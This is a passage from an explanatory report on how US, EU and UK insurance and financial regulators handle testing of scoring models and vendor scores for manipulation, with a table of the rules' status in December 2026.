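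The August 2026 draft, version 5.0, includes a question on how an insurer tests its high-risk models, with the examples "model drift, accuracy, unfair trade practices, unfair discrimination, performance degradation". The list ends with "etc.", so an examiner could bring up manipulation, but nothing on the form prompts it. The data questions list 24 types of data, from aerial imagery to weather, and cover how the model uses each one and whether it comes from inside the company or from a vendor. They don't cover whether an applicant could change the data, which is the first thing a manipulation test has to establish.

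Version 7.0 followed in November and lets examiners leave out generalized linear models, a family of formulas that includes logistic regression and many car insurance tariffs. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) explains that examiners can also leave out other fixed formulas because insurers already file their rates with the state. Industry groups had suggested basing the exclusion on whether a model is static and transparent.

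This makes sense as a guard against discrimination, since a regulator can read a fixed formula and see what it does. But it is nearly the opposite of what would guard against manipulation, because static, transparent models are the easiest for outsiders to learn. In many states the public can also read at least part of the rate filing.

Some of the new questions would help with failures that have happened elsewhere. Examiners can ask which changes to a model trigger a new validation, a question Equifax would have struggled to answer after test code reached its live server. They can also ask whether human reviewers have real authority to reverse a decision, and how often they do.

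NAIC's working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at the association's national meeting on 14–17 November 2026. If it were adopted, each state would still decide whether to use it.

### New York and Colorado

New York's insurance regulator, the DFS, issued a circular letter in July 2024 on the use of AI systems and outside consumer data, such as information bought from a broker, in underwriting and pricing. The DFS expects insurers to test for unfair discrimination before using a system and regularly afterwards, and they remain responsible for tools they buy. The letter explains how the DFS reads existing law.

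Colorado's rule on governance and risk management took effect in November 2023 for life insurers, and amendments extended it to car and health insurers in October 2025. This rule, too, is meant to prevent unfair discrimination.

Lawyers at InsureReinsure concluded in August 2025 that neither the two states' rules nor the NAIC bulletin specifically mandates red teaming. New York's cybersecurity regulation, which the DFS enforced against insurers whose quote forms leaked data, does require a penetration test every year. Penetration testers try to break in, so they should find an interface that provides data without a login, but they have no particular reason to enter a false mileage on the form and see how far the price falls.

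The same lawyers recommend voluntary red teaming and say that attorney-client privilege may keep the results confidential if the main purpose of the testing is to get legal advice. Confidentiality could make a company more willing to look for flaws. But an insurer that keeps a test privileged can't easily use it to prove to an examiner that its engine is sound.

### When the score comes from a vendor

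Insurers buy many of their scores, and the bulletin places no direct requirements on the companies that sell them. Insurers are supposed to investigate their vendors and, "where appropriate and available", obtain the right to audit them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes a concern that smaller insurers may lack the market power to make vendors comply. The regulators who drafted the bulletin knew that validation had practical limits, according to minutes from NAIC (2023), but decided to hold insurers responsible.

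This arrangement protects poorly against manipulation. An insurer that receives only a finished score can't search for easy ways to raise it, because it doesn't have the model. The vendor could run the search, but the bulletin gives no one the power to require it. A weakness in one vendor's score also affects every insurer that uses that score.

NAIC has been working on this gap, and its proposals have become milder. The first draft, from December 2025, would have given states "limited regulatory jurisdiction" over vendors (NAIC, 2025). It included a registration requirement, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. In a comment letter published by NAIC (2026), one industry commenter preferred a structure that would identify vendors with good practices and leave insurers accountable for compliance.

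The July 2026 draft, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), is closer to that position. Vendors "would be encouraged to voluntarily register" in a shared database. A vendor that did so would

- describe its models' inputs, limitations and validation
- answer regulators' requests for information by a deadline
- report material changes to a model or dataset
- have a senior leader attest each year that its governance programme is "implemented and effective".

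None of this requires a manipulation test. The yearly statement is a self-attestation, and some defence contractors' self-attestations have been far from true. Vendors can report only the material changes they know about, so the reporting requirement would probably not have caught Equifax's accidental change. The one serious threat in the draft is that a state may forbid insurers to use a vendor's data or model there if the vendor withholds information. The vendor could then lose all its insurance customers in that state, which should worry it more than a modest fine.

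The draft covers pricing and underwriting for property and casualty insurance, which includes car, home and cyber policies. It counts the output of another company's model as data, so it would probably cover a security rating that a cyber insurer uses in underwriting. It would not cover the same rating when a college uses it to exclude suppliers.

On 12 August 2026, the working group discussed the draft and heard comments on it. NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) does not record that the group adopted it. According to Mondaq, the group may produce a model law in 2026 or 2027, which individual states would then have to pass.

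Credit bureaus are a partial exception to the gap, because federal law requires them to follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and the CFPB penalised Equifax. But that law protects people from wrong information in their files and doesn't require a bureau to test its scores against credit piggybacking.

### Which scores the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect fraud. They also include systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

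The list does not cover motor, home, travel or cyber insurance, software that grades bids, or scores given to companies, such as security ratings of suppliers. It does cover software that screens job applicants. A language model that ranks résumés will therefore have to meet requirements that don't apply to a similar model that ranks tenders, although hidden text works in much the same way on both.

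Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting vulnerabilities. Protective measures must include, "where appropriate", defences against poisoned training data and against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". These requirements are much more specific than any of the American rules, and a developer could hardly show compliance without testing some attacks.

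The article less clearly covers an applicant who simply lies. The applicant has permission to fill in the form, and a false income doesn't exploit a technical flaw as a hidden instruction does. The Act's separate duty to manage risks concerns health, safety and fundamental rights, while a successful lie mainly costs the insurer money. A developer could plausibly test for poisoned data and adversarial examples without ever measuring how much an applicant gains from a false answer.

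The article also sets no attack budget or maximum success rate. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the technical detail, and their delays were one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Amendments in 2026 moved the date when those rules apply to credit scoring and to life and health insurance from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

When an insurer buys a system, the Act still binds the "provider", usually the company that developed it. For the products on the list, this closes much of the vendor gap. But the provider assesses its own compliance before selling the system, without an outside certifier. National financial supervisors can check later, when banks or insurers use it. A simple scorecard whose rules people wrote entirely by hand may not count as an AI system.

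In August 2025, the European insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on the use of AI in motor, home and other insurance outside the high-risk list. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, and covers fairness, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cyber security. Under the opinion, insurers should do more where the risk is greater. It creates no new legal duties and sets no test for manipulation.

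The EU's digital resilience law, DORA, has applied to insurers since January 2025. Under DORA, supervisors select financial firms that must undergo simulated attacks on their live systems at least every three years. Like New York's penetration tests, these simulated attacks test whether intruders could break in.

### Bank models and a voluntary standard

Bank regulators began to supervise models long before insurance regulators did. US federal guidance from 2011 called for "effective challenge", which it defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties". It didn't require challengers to ask how borrowers could game a scorecard, though a good challenger might. In April 2026, the federal agencies replaced it with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The revised guidance therefore covers a bank's credit scorecard but not a language model that reads loan applications.

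In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors issued an AI examination framework that emphasizes AI agents and outside vendors, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). Alabama will use the framework from 2027, but has told its banks that it is not a mandatory checklist and adds no supervisory requirements, according to National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026).

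The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model risk principles since May 2024. The principles require independent validation of models, but they cover banks with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, not insurers.

Any organisation can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in December 2023. The organisation assesses its AI risks, chooses controls and audits itself, and can pay an outside body to certify it. The certificate shows that the organisation has a process for managing AI, but not whether anyone has tried attacking a particular scoring engine or what happened.

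The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who is bound | Manipulation testing required? | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC model bulletin | Insurers | No, tests for errors and bias "encouraged" | State insurance regulators | Adopted by 24 states and DC as of May 2026 |
| NAIC examiner supplement | Insurers that an examiner selects | No | State insurance regulators | Version 7.0 proposed for adoption in November 2026 |
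| NAIC vendor framework | Vendors that register | No | State insurance regulators | Draft |
| New York circular letter | Insurers in New York | No, tests for discrimination | DFS | Issued July 2024 |
| New York cybersecurity regulation | Companies the DFS licenses, with some exemptions | Only for break-ins | DFS | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Developers of high-risk systems | Resilience required, but no set test | The developer, then national authorities | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
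| EIOPA opinion | Guides supervisors of EU insurers | No | National insurance supervisors | Issued August 2025 |
| DORA | Financial firms that supervisors select for attack tests | Only for break-ins | Financial supervisors | In force since January 2025 |
| US federal model risk guidance | Guides banks, without binding force | No | Federal bank regulators | Revised April 2026 |
| UK model risk principles | Banks with approved internal models | No | Prudential Regulation Authority | In effect since May 2024 |
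| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | No set test | Certification bodies, if hired | Voluntary |

Public buyers in the United States have even less guidance on scoring engines. Federal bid rules require an official to use independent judgment, and defence certification examines the supplier's security but not the engine that scores the supplier.

### The argument over prescribed tests

Insurers object to detailed requirements mainly because of the work involved. In a comment letter that NAIC published, a trade association asked regulators to delete the data questions from an early version of the examiner supplement, saying they created an "overly burdensome manual process" and used some unclear terms. Regulators received more than 20 letters about version 6.0 alone. Industry groups also opposed a question about testing for proxies, which are harmless-looking fields that stand in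 for a characteristic such as race, and regulators dropped it from version 7.0.

The research on adversarial training gives insurers a better argument against writing a test into a rule, because engines could soon be tuned to pass that test without becoming any harder to manipulate in other ways. A test designed for a car insurance tariff would also reveal little about how easily a language model can be manipulated. A small insurer with one simple formula could spend money on a procedure meant for a much larger company.

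Regulators have mostly replied that they are asking questions, not dictating methods. Iowa's insurance commissioner, Doug Ommen, said the AI evaluation tool was meant "to better understand what it is that companies are doing" and that examiners don't have to use it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025). The working group's chair, Jason Lapham, told industry that the goal for vendors was to be able to obtain information about the outside data and models insurers use, according to minutes from NAIC (2025).

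Regulators have also refused some requests. Examiners still decide whether to exclude simple models. Version 7.0 pairs questions with requests for documents so that examiners can check an insurer's description of its own controls, but the working group did not adopt the formal standards of evidence that several commenters had proposed.

Ommen's reply is reasonable, but an examiner who asks only about accuracy, drift and discrimination will not learn whether the engine can be manipulated. A question about manipulation need not prescribe a method either. An examiner could ask how much money or effort an applicant would need to cross the cut-off, and how the insurer knows. The insurer would then have to search for manipulations, but could choose any method that suited its engine. For a simple tariff, this would probably take little work.

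An insurer that buys its score would find this harder, because it would have to get the answer from the vendor. Mondaq expects insurers to pass examiners' demands on to vendors through their contracts. A large insurer can probably insist on this, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers, unless the regulator can ask the vendor directly.
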